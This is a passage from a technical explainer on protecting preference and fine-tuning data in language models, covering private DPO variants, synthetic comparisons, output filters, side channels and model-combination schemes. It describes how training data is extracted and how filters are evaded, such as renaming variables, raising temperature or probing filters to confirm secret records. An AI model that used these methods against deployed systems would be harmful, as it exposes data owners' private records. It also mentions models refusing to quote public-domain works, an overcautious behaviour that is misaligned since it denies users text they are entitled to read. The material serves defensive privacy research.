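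It is also unclear in theory how far DP stops a model from reproducing such patterns. Che and colleagues derive exact limits for extracting a single secret and for one measure of memorisation, but they leave open how DP relates to a model's reproduction of a whole dataset's statistical structure.

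## Can preference data be protected more cheaply?

Preference data is much easier to protect if only the judgements are secret. A method that hides only the judgement in each comparison kept most of the benefit of DPO at ε = 1 and added almost no training time, but it does not protect the prompts or responses. If those are secret too, a developer can train on synthetic comparisons, though the results depend heavily on which model writes the synthetic responses.

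### What may be secret in a comparison

In the first section's example, a record contains a tenant's question, two candidate letters and a housing lawyer's choice between them. A real tenant's question may contain a name and address. If the lawyer wrote the letters herself, a rival would probably want them more than the rest of the record. But if a language model wrote both letters in reply to a public prompt, only her choice is private. A choice between two letters about a boiler reveals little about her, but a choice between two answers about immigration might reveal her politics.

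Many preference datasets are of this last kind. In TL;DR, for example, people chose between model-written summaries of public Reddit posts. Ordinary differential privacy would add enough noise to hide the posts and summaries as well as the choices. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a narrower guarantee called preference privacy. It uses the same inequality as differential privacy, without δ, but the two datasets it compares contain identical text and differ in a single choice.

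### The DPO loss

For a prompt x, a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, DPO minimises

L = −log sigmoid(β log [P(y₁ | x) ÷ P₀(y₁ | x)] − β log [P(y₂ | x) ÷ P₀(y₂ | x)])

P is the probability of a response under the model being trained, and P₀ is its probability under a frozen copy from before DPO. The first logarithm measures how much more likely training has made the preferred response, and the second measures the same for the rejected one. The constant β, which Jiang and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how far the model may move from the frozen copy. The sigmoid function, 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z)), turns the difference into a probability that the preferred response is better.

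Before training, both ratios are 1, so this probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If training makes the preferred letter ten times more likely and the rejected one ten times less likely, the probability rises to 0.61 and the loss falls to 0.49.

Write ψ for the probability the model still gives to the wrong order, here about 0.4. One training step on this record moves the weights by an amount proportional to

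βψv, where v = ∇ log P(y₁ | x) − ∇ log P(y₂ | x)

So the step follows the direction v, and it gets smaller as the model comes to agree with the lawyer.

### Why one random number is enough

If the lawyer had preferred the other letter, v would point the opposite way and ψ would become 1 − ψ. Measured along the original v, the step would be β(ψ − 1) instead of βψ. Both steps lie on the same line, which is determined by the text, however many weights the model has. The judgement determines only the position on that line, so adding randomness along it is enough to hide the judgement.

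Jiang and colleagues' method, PrivDPO, replaces ψ with one of two values:

- ψ + 1 ÷ (exp(ε) − 1), with probability exp(ε) ÷ (exp(ε) + 1)
- ψ − 1 − 1 ÷ (exp(ε) − 1), with probability 1 ÷ (exp(ε) + 1)

With ψ = 0.4 and ε = 1, the new value is 0.98 about 73 per cent of the time and −1.18 the other 27 per cent. If the lawyer had made the opposite choice, the same two steps would be possible, with their probabilities swapped. Observing the step can therefore change an attacker's estimate of the odds of either choice by a factor of at most exp(1), or about 2.7. The new value still averages 0.4, so the errors tend to cancel over a large batch.

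The program multiplies each record's loss by the new value divided by ψ, which ordinary DPO already computes. This has the same effect as handling each record's gradient separately, which would take more than 100 gigabytes per record for a model with 32 billion parameters.

Developers usually run SFT on the preferred responses before DPO, which would also reveal the preferences. Jiang and colleagues instead train on both responses in each pair equally. This hides the choice, but because the model trains directly on both texts, it could memorise either of them. PrivDPO assumes that the attacker already knows the text, so it is unsuitable for a dataset whose prompts and responses themselves need protection.

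### PrivDPO and label flipping

A much older technique, randomised response, gives the same guarantee by flipping each judgement with probability q = 1 ÷ (exp(ε) + 1) before training. At ε = 1, this flips 27 per cent of the judgements. Training with ordinary DPO on the flipped data introduces a bias, because the average step shrinks from ψ to ψ − q, or from 0.4 to 0.13 in the example.

A developer can correct this bias, however. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived a loss for datasets in which a known share of the judgements are wrong by accident:

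L′ = [(1 − q) × L(as recorded) − q × L(reversed)] ÷ (1 − 2q)

When q = 1 ÷ (exp(ε) + 1), this loss produces the same two steps as PrivDPO, with the same probabilities, so PrivDPO is mathematically equivalent to flipping labels at random and correcting the loss. Jiang and colleagues tested flipping only without the correction, so their comparison of PrivDPO with flipping measures the value of the correction. They also tested two older unbiased ways of randomising ψ, which add more noise than this guarantee needs. PrivDPO ranked responses more accurately than both.

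The equivalence also suggests a way to train for several passes with less privacy loss. PrivDPO draws new random numbers each time it uses a record, so three passes at ε = 1 each add up to ε = 3. A developer who flips the labels once and trains only on the flipped version can make any number of passes for a total of ε = 1. Deleting the original labels would also protect them from a later data breach.

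The correction removes the bias but not the noise. In a simplified model, Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound that is 1 ÷ (1 − 2q) times the bound for clean data and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. Matching the clean-data bound would therefore take about 4.7 times as many comparisons at ε = 1 and 17 times as many at ε = 0.5. These figures are only a rough guide for real language models, but they suggest that small, expensive sets of expert judgements will lose the most accuracy.

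### Results for models with 3 to 32 billion parameters

Jiang and colleagues tested PrivDPO on TL;DR and two sets of chatbot conversations, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. Each dataset has between 64,000 and 161,000 comparisons. The table gives the percentage of held-out comparisons in which Qwen2.5-3B ranked the response that people had preferred higher than the other.

| Dataset | Flipping, ε = 0.5 | PrivDPO, ε = 0.5 | Flipping, ε = 1 | PrivDPO, ε = 1 | Ordinary DPO |
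|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 58.6 | 59.4 | 60.3 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| TL;DR | 63.8 | 65.7 | 66.2 | 67.1 | 67.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 67.4 | 68.2 | 70.4 | 70.8 | 71.8 |

At ε = 1, PrivDPO came within 1.2 percentage points of ordinary DPO on all three datasets. The largest loss among the three small models tested was 2.7 points. PrivDPO's advantage over uncorrected flipping was sometimes tiny, at 0.4 points on UltraFeedback. It had a much larger reward margin, the average gap between the two responses' scores, but uncorrected flipping teaches a model to be less confident, so a smaller margin doesn't necessarily mean a worse ranking.

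The correction made more difference in larger models. These are the results on Anthropic-HH at ε = 0.5:

| Qwen2.5 model | Flipping | PrivDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 58.6% | 59.4% |
| 7 billion | 58.9% | 63.2% |
| 14 billion | 59.1% | 65.6% |
| 32 billion | 55.5% | 65.2% |

This comparison doesn't include ordinary DPO for the larger models, so it doesn't show how much accuracy they lost because of the privacy protection. Most results also come from a single training run, although preliminary repeats varied by only about one point.

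With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the small PrivDPO models' answers won 40 to 50 per cent of comparisons with those of ordinary DPO models at ε = 0.5. Equal quality would give 50 per cent, so the loss of quality was noticeable in some cases, particularly on Anthropic-HH.

Jiang and colleagues also tried to guess the judgements from the finished models. They measured how much training improved the guesses on training comparisons and subtracted the improvement on new comparisons. The difference was 7 to 10 percentage points with ordinary DPO and about one point or less with PrivDPO. They describe this attack as a basic check rather than a worst-case test.

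The guarantee covers one comparison at a time, so if the lawyer judged hundreds of them, an attacker might still infer her politics from the pattern. Jiang and colleagues leave protection for each person to future research.

A second experiment supports hiding only the labels, though its headline result is misleading. Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, trained models to predict typical answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. For Qwen3.5-9B, label flipping's lowest average error was 0.089, compared with 0.145 for DP-SGD and 0.092 without privacy. But this was at ε = 16, where flipping would be expected to change less than one of the 1,500 training labels. The dataset also contained 20 paraphrases of each question with separately randomised labels, so the guarantee for the underlying answer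 was 20 times weaker than the stated ε implies.

The test on a different set of opinion questions is more informative. The similarity between the model's answers and people's answers rose from 0.686 before training to 0.843 after ordinary training. With label flipping, it reached 0.836 at ε = 5 but only 0.748 at ε = 1, so the stronger guarantee lost more than half of the improvement.

### Hiding the whole record with noisy training

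If the text is secret, the obvious option is to apply DP-SGD or a similar method to preference training. Research on this began with *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which adapted PPO. When Jiang and colleagues used DP-SGD with DPO on Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy on Anthropic-HH was 55 per cent even at ε = 16, compared with 64 per cent for ordinary DPO, and training took six times as long.

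That result probably understates how well DP-SGD can work. Jiang and colleagues tried several clipping limits but kept a learning rate meant for ordinary DPO. In *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, Gao and Yang (2026) searched for better settings and chose a learning rate 20 times higher for Pythia-2.8B. They used half of each dataset for private SFT and the other half for private DPO, so that ε did not add up across the two stages for any record. On Anthropic-HH, GPT-4o chose this model's answers over the dataset's preferred responses 36.7 per cent of the time at ε = 4 and 38.7 per cent of the time without privacy.

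A better optimiser may also help. In 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed DP-AdamW, which adds noise to AdamW, the optimiser developers commonly use to train language models. AdamW uses running averages of past gradients and their squares to adjust the step size for each weight. Noise inflates the average of the squares, so DP-AdamW subtracts the expected increase. The table shows scores from a separate reward model for answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where higher is better.

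| Training method | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with DP-AdamW | 1.49 | 1.88 | 1.87 |
| DPO with DP-SGD | 1.50 | 1.69 | 1.65 |
| PPO with DP-AdamW | 1.50 | 1.85 | 1.84 |
| PPO with DP-SGD | 1.46 | 1.66 | 1.62 |

With DPO, DP-AdamW scored 12 per cent higher than DP-SGD at ε = 3, but the gap was 14 per cent without any privacy. DP-AdamW's advantage therefore seems to come from AdamW being a better optimiser in general, not from coping better with noise.

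The table is weak evidence that privacy at ε = 3 doesn't reduce performance. The published algorithm clips the average gradient of a whole batch instead of each record's gradient. One record could then change the entire clipped average, so larger batches wouldn't reduce the noise in the usual way. That makes it surprising that the model performed as well as one trained without privacy. Chen and colleagues also describe two ways of calculating ε, and say that one doesn't directly apply to how they drew their batches. The DPO model scored better at ε = 0 (1.60), where it can learn nothing from the data, than at ε = 1.

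### Training on synthetic comparisons

Gao and Yang's own method, DPPrefSyn, avoids training the language model on the real comparisons at all. It learns what people tend to prefer, then applies those preferences to new text:

1. A public embedding model turns each prompt and response into a vector. The program subtracts the rejected response's vector from the preferred one's, and privately compresses the difference from about 1,000 numbers to 20.
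2. A private clustering method sorts the differences into five groups, which may reflect different tastes, such as simple or technical answers.
3. DP-SGD trains a small reward model for each group. Each has only 20 weights, so there is far less total noise than in a model with billions.
4. A language model writes five responses to each prompt in a large public set (52,000 prompts in the OpenAssistant experiment). For each prompt, the program picks a group at random, with larger groups more likely, and uses its reward model to score the responses.
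5. The highest-scoring response becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. The program discards the pair if their scores are too close.

The ε guarantee covers each real record in full, including its text. The developer can train any number of models on the synthetic dataset, with any method, without weakening the guarantee.

The table gives Pythia-2.8B's win rates after SFT and DPO against the preferred responses in each dataset, as judged by GPT-4o. OpenAssistant is a set of chatbot conversations with 14,167 training comparisons.

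| Dataset | Before training | Real data, no privacy | Real data, DP-SGD, ε = 4 | DPPrefSyn, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 2.1% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 11.9% |
| Anthropic-HH | 12.1% | 38.7% | 36.7% | 56.5% |
| TL;DR | 11.6% | 64.5% | 63.0% | 68.6% |

DPPrefSyn did better than ordinary training on the real data, which can't be a benefit of privacy. Much of the improvement came from the synthetic responses, which were written by a Llama chat model. On Anthropic-HH, the model reached 55.0 per cent after SFT on the best-scoring responses, and DPO added only 1.6 points. When Gao and Yang gave the DP-SGD baseline responses from the same Llama model on OpenAssistant, its win rate rose from 6.1 to 9.5 per cent, which closed more than half of the gap.

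Whether synthetic preference data outperforms DP-SGD on the real data can depend on the model that generates the responses. When Gao and Yang trained Llama-3-8B on OpenAssistant at ε = 4, DPPrefSyn's win rate was 60.3 per cent with responses from Qwen-3-4B-Instruct, but 42.3 per cent with responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. DP-SGD reached 45.8 per cent. Removing the privacy noise from DPPrefSyn improved its scores by less than two points, so the generator mattered much more than ε. Their controls don't include a version that chooses between the synthetic responses at random or with a public reward model, so it's unclear how much the private judgements contributed.

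### Why membership attacks still worked on DP-SGD

Gao and Yang also tested whether an attacker could tell which OpenAssistant comparisons a model had trained on. They used PREMIA, a membership attack for preference data (explained in a later section), on 1,000 comparisons used in training and 1,000 that were not.

| Model | Real data, no privacy | Real data, DP-SGD, ε = 4 | DPPrefSyn, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
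| Qwen-3-4B | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.50–0.51 |

These figures are AUCs, where 0.5 means random guessing. They suggest that DP-SGD helped only a little, which is consistent with its guarantee because, ignoring δ, ε = 4 allows an AUC of up to 0.98. Ruling out an AUC of 0.70 would take an ε below about 0.85, so the chosen ε guaranteed little protection against this attack. Models with the same ε can leak very different amounts, so the weak guarantee doesn't explain why the AUC was 0.70 rather than, say, 0.55.

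Most of DPPrefSyn's apparent advantage comes from the attack used to test it. PREMIA tests for signs that a model has trained on particular text, and the DPPrefSyn models never trained on the real comparisons. The attack's AUCs stayed between 0.50 and 0.51 when Gao and Yang removed the privacy noise, so the noise can't explain why the attack failed. A fairer test would look for a record's influence on the small reward models or on which synthetic responses they select.

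The low AUCs are still useful as a control. If the training comparisons had looked different from the others, the attack would probably have had some success on the DPPrefSyn models too. It didn't, which makes it more likely that the DP-SGD models did leak membership.

### Choosing a method for each secret

The right method depends on which parts of the record are secret and whether the model needs to learn from the real text.

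| Secret | Method | Measured cost in alignment quality |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements only | PrivDPO, or flipped labels with a corrected loss | 0.2 to 2.7 points of accuracy at ε = 1, and 0.9 to 5.6 at ε = 0.5 |
| Whole record, and the real text can be replaced | DPPrefSyn | From a gain of 27 points in win rate to a loss of 17 at ε = 4, depending mainly on the generator |
| Whole record, and the model must learn from the real text | DP-SGD, or possibly DP-AdamW | 1.5 to 13 points of win rate at ε = 4 with DP-SGD |

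The performance loss in the first row isn't directly comparable with the others, because accuracy measures how well a model ranks existing responses and win rate measures the quality of the responses it generates. The first method needs the fewest changes to an existing training program. DPPrefSyn needs public prompts and a good generator whose licence allows this use.

If a developer paid the housing lawyer to write both letters, PrivDPO would leave the letters exposed, and DPPrefSyn would replace them with a model's attempts. DP-SGD would let the model learn from her letters, but with some loss of quality. None of the three stops a rival from learning the general preferences from the finished model's answers.

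## Can output filters and a restricted interface stop regurgitation?

Output filters can stop a model from reproducing its training records word for word, but reworded copies often get past them, and blocking a text can reveal that it was in the training data. Interface limits make extraction slower and more expensive but don't rule it out. Filters and interface limits leave the memorised data in the model, so they protect only models that the developer runs on its own servers.

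### How MemFree decoding works

The simplest output filter compares each finished answer with the training data and discards any that match. This works badly when the model assigns a very high probability to a memorised passage, because it produces the same passage on every retry. *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) proposed MemFree decoding, which works during generation.

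The developer first splits every training record into overlapping runs of n tokens, called n-grams, and stores them. Ippolito and colleagues used n = 10. Each time the model chooses a token, a filter checks whether that token and the nine before it form a stored n-gram. If they do, the filter sets the token's probability to zero and the model chooses another. Suppose a housing lawyer's letter in the training data contains "Please arrange for a qualified engineer to repair the boiler", and each word is one token. The model can write the first nine words, but the filter blocks "boiler", so the model might write "heating" instead.

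A Bloom filter makes the store small and fast. It is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add an n-gram, the program applies several hash functions, each of which picks a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up an n-gram, it checks the same positions. If any bit is 0, the n-gram is definitely not in the store. If all of them are 1, it probably is, but other n-grams may have set those bits by coincidence. A Bloom filter therefore never misses a stored n-gram, but it sometimes reports one that isn't there. With b bits per n-gram and the best number of hash functions, this false-positive rate is

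f = exp(−b × (ln 2)²)

A dataset of 939,000 records, each 540 tokens long, would produce about 500 million distinct n-grams. At 10 bits per n-gram, the filter would take up 5 billion bits, or 625 megabytes. Using about seven hash functions minimises the false-positive rate, which is then about 0.8 per cent.

At that rate, the filter wrongly blocks about four tokens in a 500-token answer, and the model replaces each with its next choice. In ordinary prose the replacement is often a harmless synonym. In a calculation it could change a correct £1,800 to a wrong figure, and in code it could cause a bug. Repeating the lookup doesn't help, because the result is always the same. Using 20 bits per n-gram would reduce the errors to about one in 15,000 tokens, and the filter would still need only 1.25 gigabytes.

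MemFree is very effective against exact copying. A version of GPT-Neo with 6 billion parameters reproduced more than 12,000 training passages verbatim without it and four with it. Those four got through because Ippolito and colleagues had stored only n-grams that occurred at least ten times in the training data, which reduced the filter from 40.5 gigabytes to 1.6. A developer protecting post-training data should store every n-gram, since the most sensitive details may occur only once and the dataset is small enough to make this practical.

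The lookups take little time. Ippolito and colleagues ran 10,000 of them in about 50 milliseconds on one processor core. *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (2024) reports that MemFree slowed text generation by 7 or 8 per cent overall.

The larger drawback is that the filter can block correct answers, because some of them have to repeat the training data. Ippolito and colleagues checked the reference answers for several standard tests against their filter. In summaries of US bills, 3.0 per cent of ten-token runs matched the filter, compared with a false-positive rate of about 1 per cent. Many of the genuine matches were names of laws. If the lawyer's training letters cite "Section 11 of the Landlord and Tenant Act 1985", which is about ten tokens long, the filter could stop the model from citing it correctly.

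A developer can leave such phrases out of the filter or use longer n-grams. *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* found that setting n = 24 caused almost no loss of usefulness but gave less protection.

### Copies with small changes

MemFree requires a change in only one token out of every ten. Once the model writes "heating" instead of "boiler", the next nine n-grams all contain the new word, so the model can return to the lawyer's wording until the filter blocks another token. Ippolito and colleagues found that models often produced close copies this way without an attacker's help, by replacing "and" with "&", misspelling a word or changing the punctuation.

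An attacker can also evade a filter by asking for a different style. In 2022, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot had an optional filter that blocked suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code. It blocked a famous function from the video game Quake, but Ippolito and colleagues obtained a near-copy by giving the variables French names. In another test, a version of GPT-3 continued 30 of 42 open-source licences almost word for word. It did so for 25 when the prompt was in lower case and 13 when it was in capitals. A filter that ignores case would catch those copies, but not the copy with French variable names.

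Templated problems are even easier to disguise. The £15,000 version of the loan question shares at most seven consecutive words with the original, so it would probably pass a ten-token filter. *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* tested MemFree with n-grams of 6, 12 and 24 tokens and found it ineffective at all three lengths against near-duplicates and text that kept the original's meaning.

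A model can also produce text that is not in the filter. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) removed passages from a pre-training dataset, along with any text that shared an n-gram with them, and trained new models from scratch. These models could still complete some of the removed passages exactly. A developer who deduplicates a dataset should therefore build the filter from the original version, because the model may reconstruct deleted records from similar ones.

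*Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes rewriting copied passages instead of blocking single tokens. Its method, BloomScrub, lets the model finish its answer, then uses a Bloom filter to find passages copied from a protected collection, ignoring case, spacing and punctuation. A second model then rewrites the answer. BloomScrub repeats these steps until no copied passage exceeds a set length, and it can refuse to answer if rewriting fails.

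They tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model they had fine-tuned on news articles, so the results are more relevant to post-training data than those of most filter tests. The table gives the longest passage any answer copied from the rest of the article it was continuing, and a word-overlap score for answers to factual questions about the articles.

| Method | Longest copy, *New York Times* | Longest copy, CNN and *Daily Mail* | Factual score, *New York Times* | Factual score, CNN and *Daily Mail* |
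|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 542 characters | 314 characters | 47.9% | 27.7% |
| Instruction not to copy | 542 | 575 | 44.2% | 27.4% |
| MemFree | 73 | 164 | 45.0% | 25.8% |
| BloomScrub | 54 | 50 | 47.8% | 27.7% |

About 20 per cent of the unprotected answers contained a copied passage of more than 100 characters, and BloomScrub removed almost all of these. With refusals switched on, it guarantees that no copied passage exceeds the limit. The guarantee covers only wording, and Zhang and colleagues describe certified protection from non-literal copying as an open problem. Rewriting also adds a delay, because the user has to wait for the whole answer and, if it contains a long copy, for at least one revision.

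### Filters that compare meaning

An embedding-based filter could catch reworded copies. The developer would embed every training record in advance, embed each answer before sending it, and block any answer whose similarity to a record exceeds a threshold, such as the 0.95 used in the OLMo 2 experiment.

The search itself takes little compute because, as Barbero and colleagues point out, it is a single matrix multiplication. If each embedding has 1,000 numbers, comparing an answer with 939,000 records takes about 1.9 billion arithmetic operations, while a model with 7 billion weights needs about 14 billion to generate one token.

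Most of the delay comes from holding text back until there is enough of it to embed. At 50 tokens per second, a user would wait ten seconds for a 500-token answer that would otherwise start to appear almost immediately. Checking the answer every 100 tokens would reduce the wait to two seconds, but short pieces of text are harder to match reliably.

Wrongly blocked answers are a bigger problem, because two texts can score above 0.95 just because they share a format and some phrasing. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is a leak, and a filter catches every leak but also blocks 1 per cent of the other answers. Out of a million answers, it would block 1,000 leaks and 9,990 legitimate answers, so about 10 in every 11 blocked answers would be legitimate.

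The filter would also tend to block the answers that the training was meant to produce. The developer paid for the lawyer's letter so that the model would learn to give similar answers when a tenant asks about a broken boiler. Lowering the threshold to catch more paraphrases would block more of these answers.

One compromise would be to block an output only if it contains a training prompt that the user didn't supply. This could stop the template attack, in which the model generates the tenant's question itself, but it wouldn't protect the letter from someone who asks that question.

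### What deployed services block

The filters that large companies describe publicly mostly look for public or third-party text. Microsoft describes the filter on its Azure cloud service as "snippet matching" against an index of third-party text and public code. GitHub compares Copilot's suggestions, together with the surrounding code, against an index of public repositories in stretches of about 150 characters, and reports matches in less than 1 per cent of suggestions. The loan question has only 114 characters, so a similar filter might miss it even if its index included the developer's private data.

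Google's Gemini models stop generating when they trigger a "recitation" check. Google's *Troubleshooting guide* explains that the output "may resemble certain data" and advises developers to make their prompts as unique as possible and raise the temperature, a setting that makes outputs more random. An attacker can follow the same advice to try to avoid the check.

Users have complained that the check blocks their own material. *finishReason*, a post by Daniel on Google's developer forum, describes a legal assistant built on a Gemini 3 model that summarises contracts, leases and police reports. The check repeatedly cut off its answers about documents that users had uploaded. In *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API*, Halas reports the same problem when translating a website, and every source the filter listed was a page on that site. A reply on the forum said there was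 no way to bypass the check. These complaints don't show how often such errors occur, but they illustrate a weakness of filters that ignore where the text in an answer came from.

*Extracting books from production language models* provides some evidence of how well such defences work. Gemini 2.5 Pro's recitation check interrupted some early attempts, but the researchers still recovered 76.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel for about $2.44. They recovered 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and, for about $120, 95.8 per cent from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of their experiments recovered no more than 10 per cent of a book, and all four companies whose models they tested have since released newer ones. Popular books tend to appear many times in pre-training data, so these percentages are a poor guide to the risk for a letter that appears once in a fine-tuning set.

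### How a filter can reveal training data

An attacker can use a filter that blocks training text to learn whether a text was in the training data. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) calls this a side channel because the information leaks from the system around the model. If a system with an exact filter outputs an n-gram, that n-gram isn't in the protected dataset.

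Showing that a text is in the dataset is harder, since a model may fail to produce it for reasons other than the filter. If users can turn the filter off, an attacker can compare the answers with and without it. Microsoft, for example, leaves its protected-text and code filters on by default but lets customers turn them off. If the filter is permanent, the attacker can repeat the text in the prompt until it becomes the obvious continuation. A capable model will then produce it unless the filter blocks it.

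An attacker who knew the words around the tenant's address in the lawyer's letter could test one house number after another until the filter blocked one. This would work even if the model hadn't memorised the letter. Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated this with GPT-Neo models by adding 1,000 secret cryptographic keys to the filter but not to the training data. They recovered about 90 per cent of the keys, with an average of roughly 340,000 queries. They also used Copilot's filter to infer that GitHub had last collected training data around October 2021.

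Differentially private training doesn't prevent this, because the filter contains the records themselves. Removing one record changes what the filter blocks, however much noise the developer added in training. The Bloom filter's errors don't hide much either, because at a false-positive rate of 0.8 per cent, the chance that it wrongly blocks both of two unrelated n-grams is about one in 15,000.

Some services tell users when the filter finds a match. Microsoft's filter can return the web address and licence of the code it detected, which helps programmers comply with the licence. Reporting matches is fairly harmless when the index is public. For example, GitHub's index now covers all public repositories, so a match shows that the code is public, but not that a model trained on it. But if a filter were built from a private dataset, a match would be strong evidence that the text was in that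 dataset. The developer could add decoy texts to the filter to make matches less informative, but the decoys would block more legitimate answers.

### How deduplication can reveal training data

Deduplication creates a similar side channel if an attacker can contribute records. Suppose the developer deletes every copy of a duplicated record. The attacker submits a near-copy of the lawyer's letter, adding an unusual feature that the model would easily memorise. If the finished model shows no sign of that feature, deduplication probably removed the near-copy because the original letter was in the dataset.

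Debenedetti and colleagues tested this mainly on image classifiers. When the developer deleted all copies, the attack identified 98 per cent of the targeted training images while wrongly flagging 0.01 per cent of other images. Without deduplication, the best attack they tested identified 6.3 per cent at the same error rate. Keeping one copy of each exact duplicate reduced the attack's success to 40.9 per cent. But when deduplication also covered near-duplicates, an attacker who planted eight of them succeeded 90.4 per cent of the time, even though the developer kept one copy.

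Deduplication can also invalidate a differential-privacy guarantee. One record can determine whether deduplication deletes hundreds of planted near-copies, so removing that record may change hundreds of records in the training data. With 256 planted near-copies, a system with a stated ε of 1 had a true ε of at least 7.5, and one with a stated ε of 3 had a true ε of at least 22.

Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplication, because repeated records are a greater privacy risk. Developers who write or commission all their own data can largely ignore this attack, since outsiders can't plant the copies.

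### Restricting the interface

Enforcing the chat template is the most direct defence against the template attack, but the server also has to treat any special tokens that users type as ordinary text. Honest users can no longer use their own prompt formats, have the model continue a document directly, or write the opening of the assistant's reply.

An enforced template doesn't stop text-only extraction, as the experiments with planted records and the attack on ChatGPT by Nasr and colleagues showed.

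Hiding token probabilities forces attackers to find memorised text by sampling, which can take hundreds of queries per passage. It also prevents honest users from seeing how confident the model is, which a business might use to decide which automated classifications a person should check. Hiding the probabilities isn't enough to prevent extraction, since the researchers who extracted books had no access to them.

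A cap on repeated sampling best protects rare records. If a model produces a certain maths question once in 100,000 samples, an attacker limited to 1,000 samples has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it. The cap is less useful against a rival who wants as many records as possible and doesn't mind which. In Furukawa and Oprea's experiment with planted records, cutting queries by 90 per cent reduced recovered questions by only about two-thirds. Caps also inconvenience people who generate many answers to choose the best one or to test the model's reliability.

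An attacker can avoid a cap by using several accounts. The developer could compare queries across accounts, but this can create another side channel. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a security filter for an image classifier that rejected any query too similar to an earlier one, whoever had sent it. They could tell with perfect accuracy whether another user had already submitted an image by submitting it themselves and seeing whether the filter rejected it. A shared limit on similar prompts could expose customers' prompts in the same way.

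Developers can also train a model not to recite. *ParaPO* (2025) describes preference training with a paraphrase as the preferred response and memorised text as the rejected one. The trained model recites less, and a system prompt can still allow it to quote, but the memorised text remains in the model. Instructing a model not to copy is less reliable, as the results for news articles show.

Refusals can also be inconsistent. In the book experiments, GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later complied with an identical one. In *RECAP*, Duarte, Li and colleagues (2025) also recovered text from models that had initially refused, and they note that models sometimes refuse to quote public-domain works. Those refusals deny honest users some text they have every right to read.

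Refusal training is poorly suited to post-training data. A model can learn to recognise a request for a chapter of a novel, but the developer wants it to answer a request for a letter about a broken boiler. Applying ParaPO's method to private records would also mean training on those records again.

None of these defences works once a model's weights are released, for the reasons given in the first section. Releasing the Bloom filter with the weights would make extraction easier, because attackers could test guesses against it without running the model. Attackers could check about 200,000 n-grams a second on a single processor core at the speed Ippolito and colleagues measured.

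## Can combining models trained on separate parts of the data prevent copying?

Combining two models trained on separate halves of a dataset can prevent most copying, as long as no record in one half has a near-copy in the other. In the most thorough test so far, the share of ten-digit identifiers that an attacker could recover fell from 73 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. Earlier versions of the method leaked far more. Every version protects only models that the developer runs on its own servers.

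### What one model knows and the other doesn't

Suppose a developer splits a dataset in two and fine-tunes a copy of the same base model on each part. The first model may have memorised the housing lawyer's letter, which is in its part of the data. The second wasn't trained on the letter and is very unlikely to write it by chance, but both models have learned from other examples how to write to a landlord. If a program combines their probabilities so that a token scores highly only when both models give it a high probability, the combined system should keep this shared skill without reproducing the letter's exact wording.

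Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed this as a way to stop models from copying protected works. They also defined a guarantee for it, near access-freeness (NAF). In its strictest form, a model satisfies NAF with strength k if, for every protected record, every prompt x and every output y,

P(y | x) ≤ exp(k) × P_safe(y | x)

P_safe is the probability under a model that never saw the record. (Vyas and colleagues use powers of 2, which only changes the units of k.) If the safe model would write a passage from the letter once in 10¹⁵ attempts and k is 5, the protected model writes it at most once in about 7 × 10¹² attempts.

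The formula resembles the one for differential privacy, but it limits only what the model outputs. Vyas and colleagues point out that a model could store its whole training set in its weights and still satisfy NAF. In return, the developer can use any ordinary training method and doesn't have to add noise.

### The minimum rule

Their main algorithm, CP-Δ, takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each output and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

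P(y | x) = min(P₁(y | x), P₂(y | x)) ÷ Z

Z is the sum of all the minimums. The method guarantees a k of at most −log Z, so the guarantee is strong when the two models mostly agree. Summing over every possible answer would take far too long, so in practice the program applies the rule to one token at a time.

Combining models this way can still leave a memorised token with a high probability. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of ten tokens. The first model has memorised a record and gives the record's next token a probability of 0.91 and each other token 0.01. The second model gives every token 0.10. The smaller of the two probabilities is 0.10 for the memorised token and 0.01 for each of the other nine, so Z, their sum, is 0.19. After rescaling, the memorised token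 has a probability of 0.10 ÷ 0.19, or about 0.53.

The second model limited the memorised token's probability to 0.10. But the first model was so certain that it gave each of the other tokens only 0.01, so rescaling raised the memorised token's probability again. The problem gets worse as the first model becomes more certain. If the first model gives the memorised token 0.9991 and each of the others 0.0001, the memorised token's combined probability is 0.99.

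Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that CP-Δ can even allow verbatim copying. He constructs a training method that stores each record under a description of its ideas. Given that description, one model is certain of the record, so the minimum of the models' probabilities is zero for every other output, and CP-Δ reproduces the record every time. Ordinary training doesn't build such a lookup table, but a model that has seen the same records 50 times can be nearly as certain of them.

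### Relative probabilities

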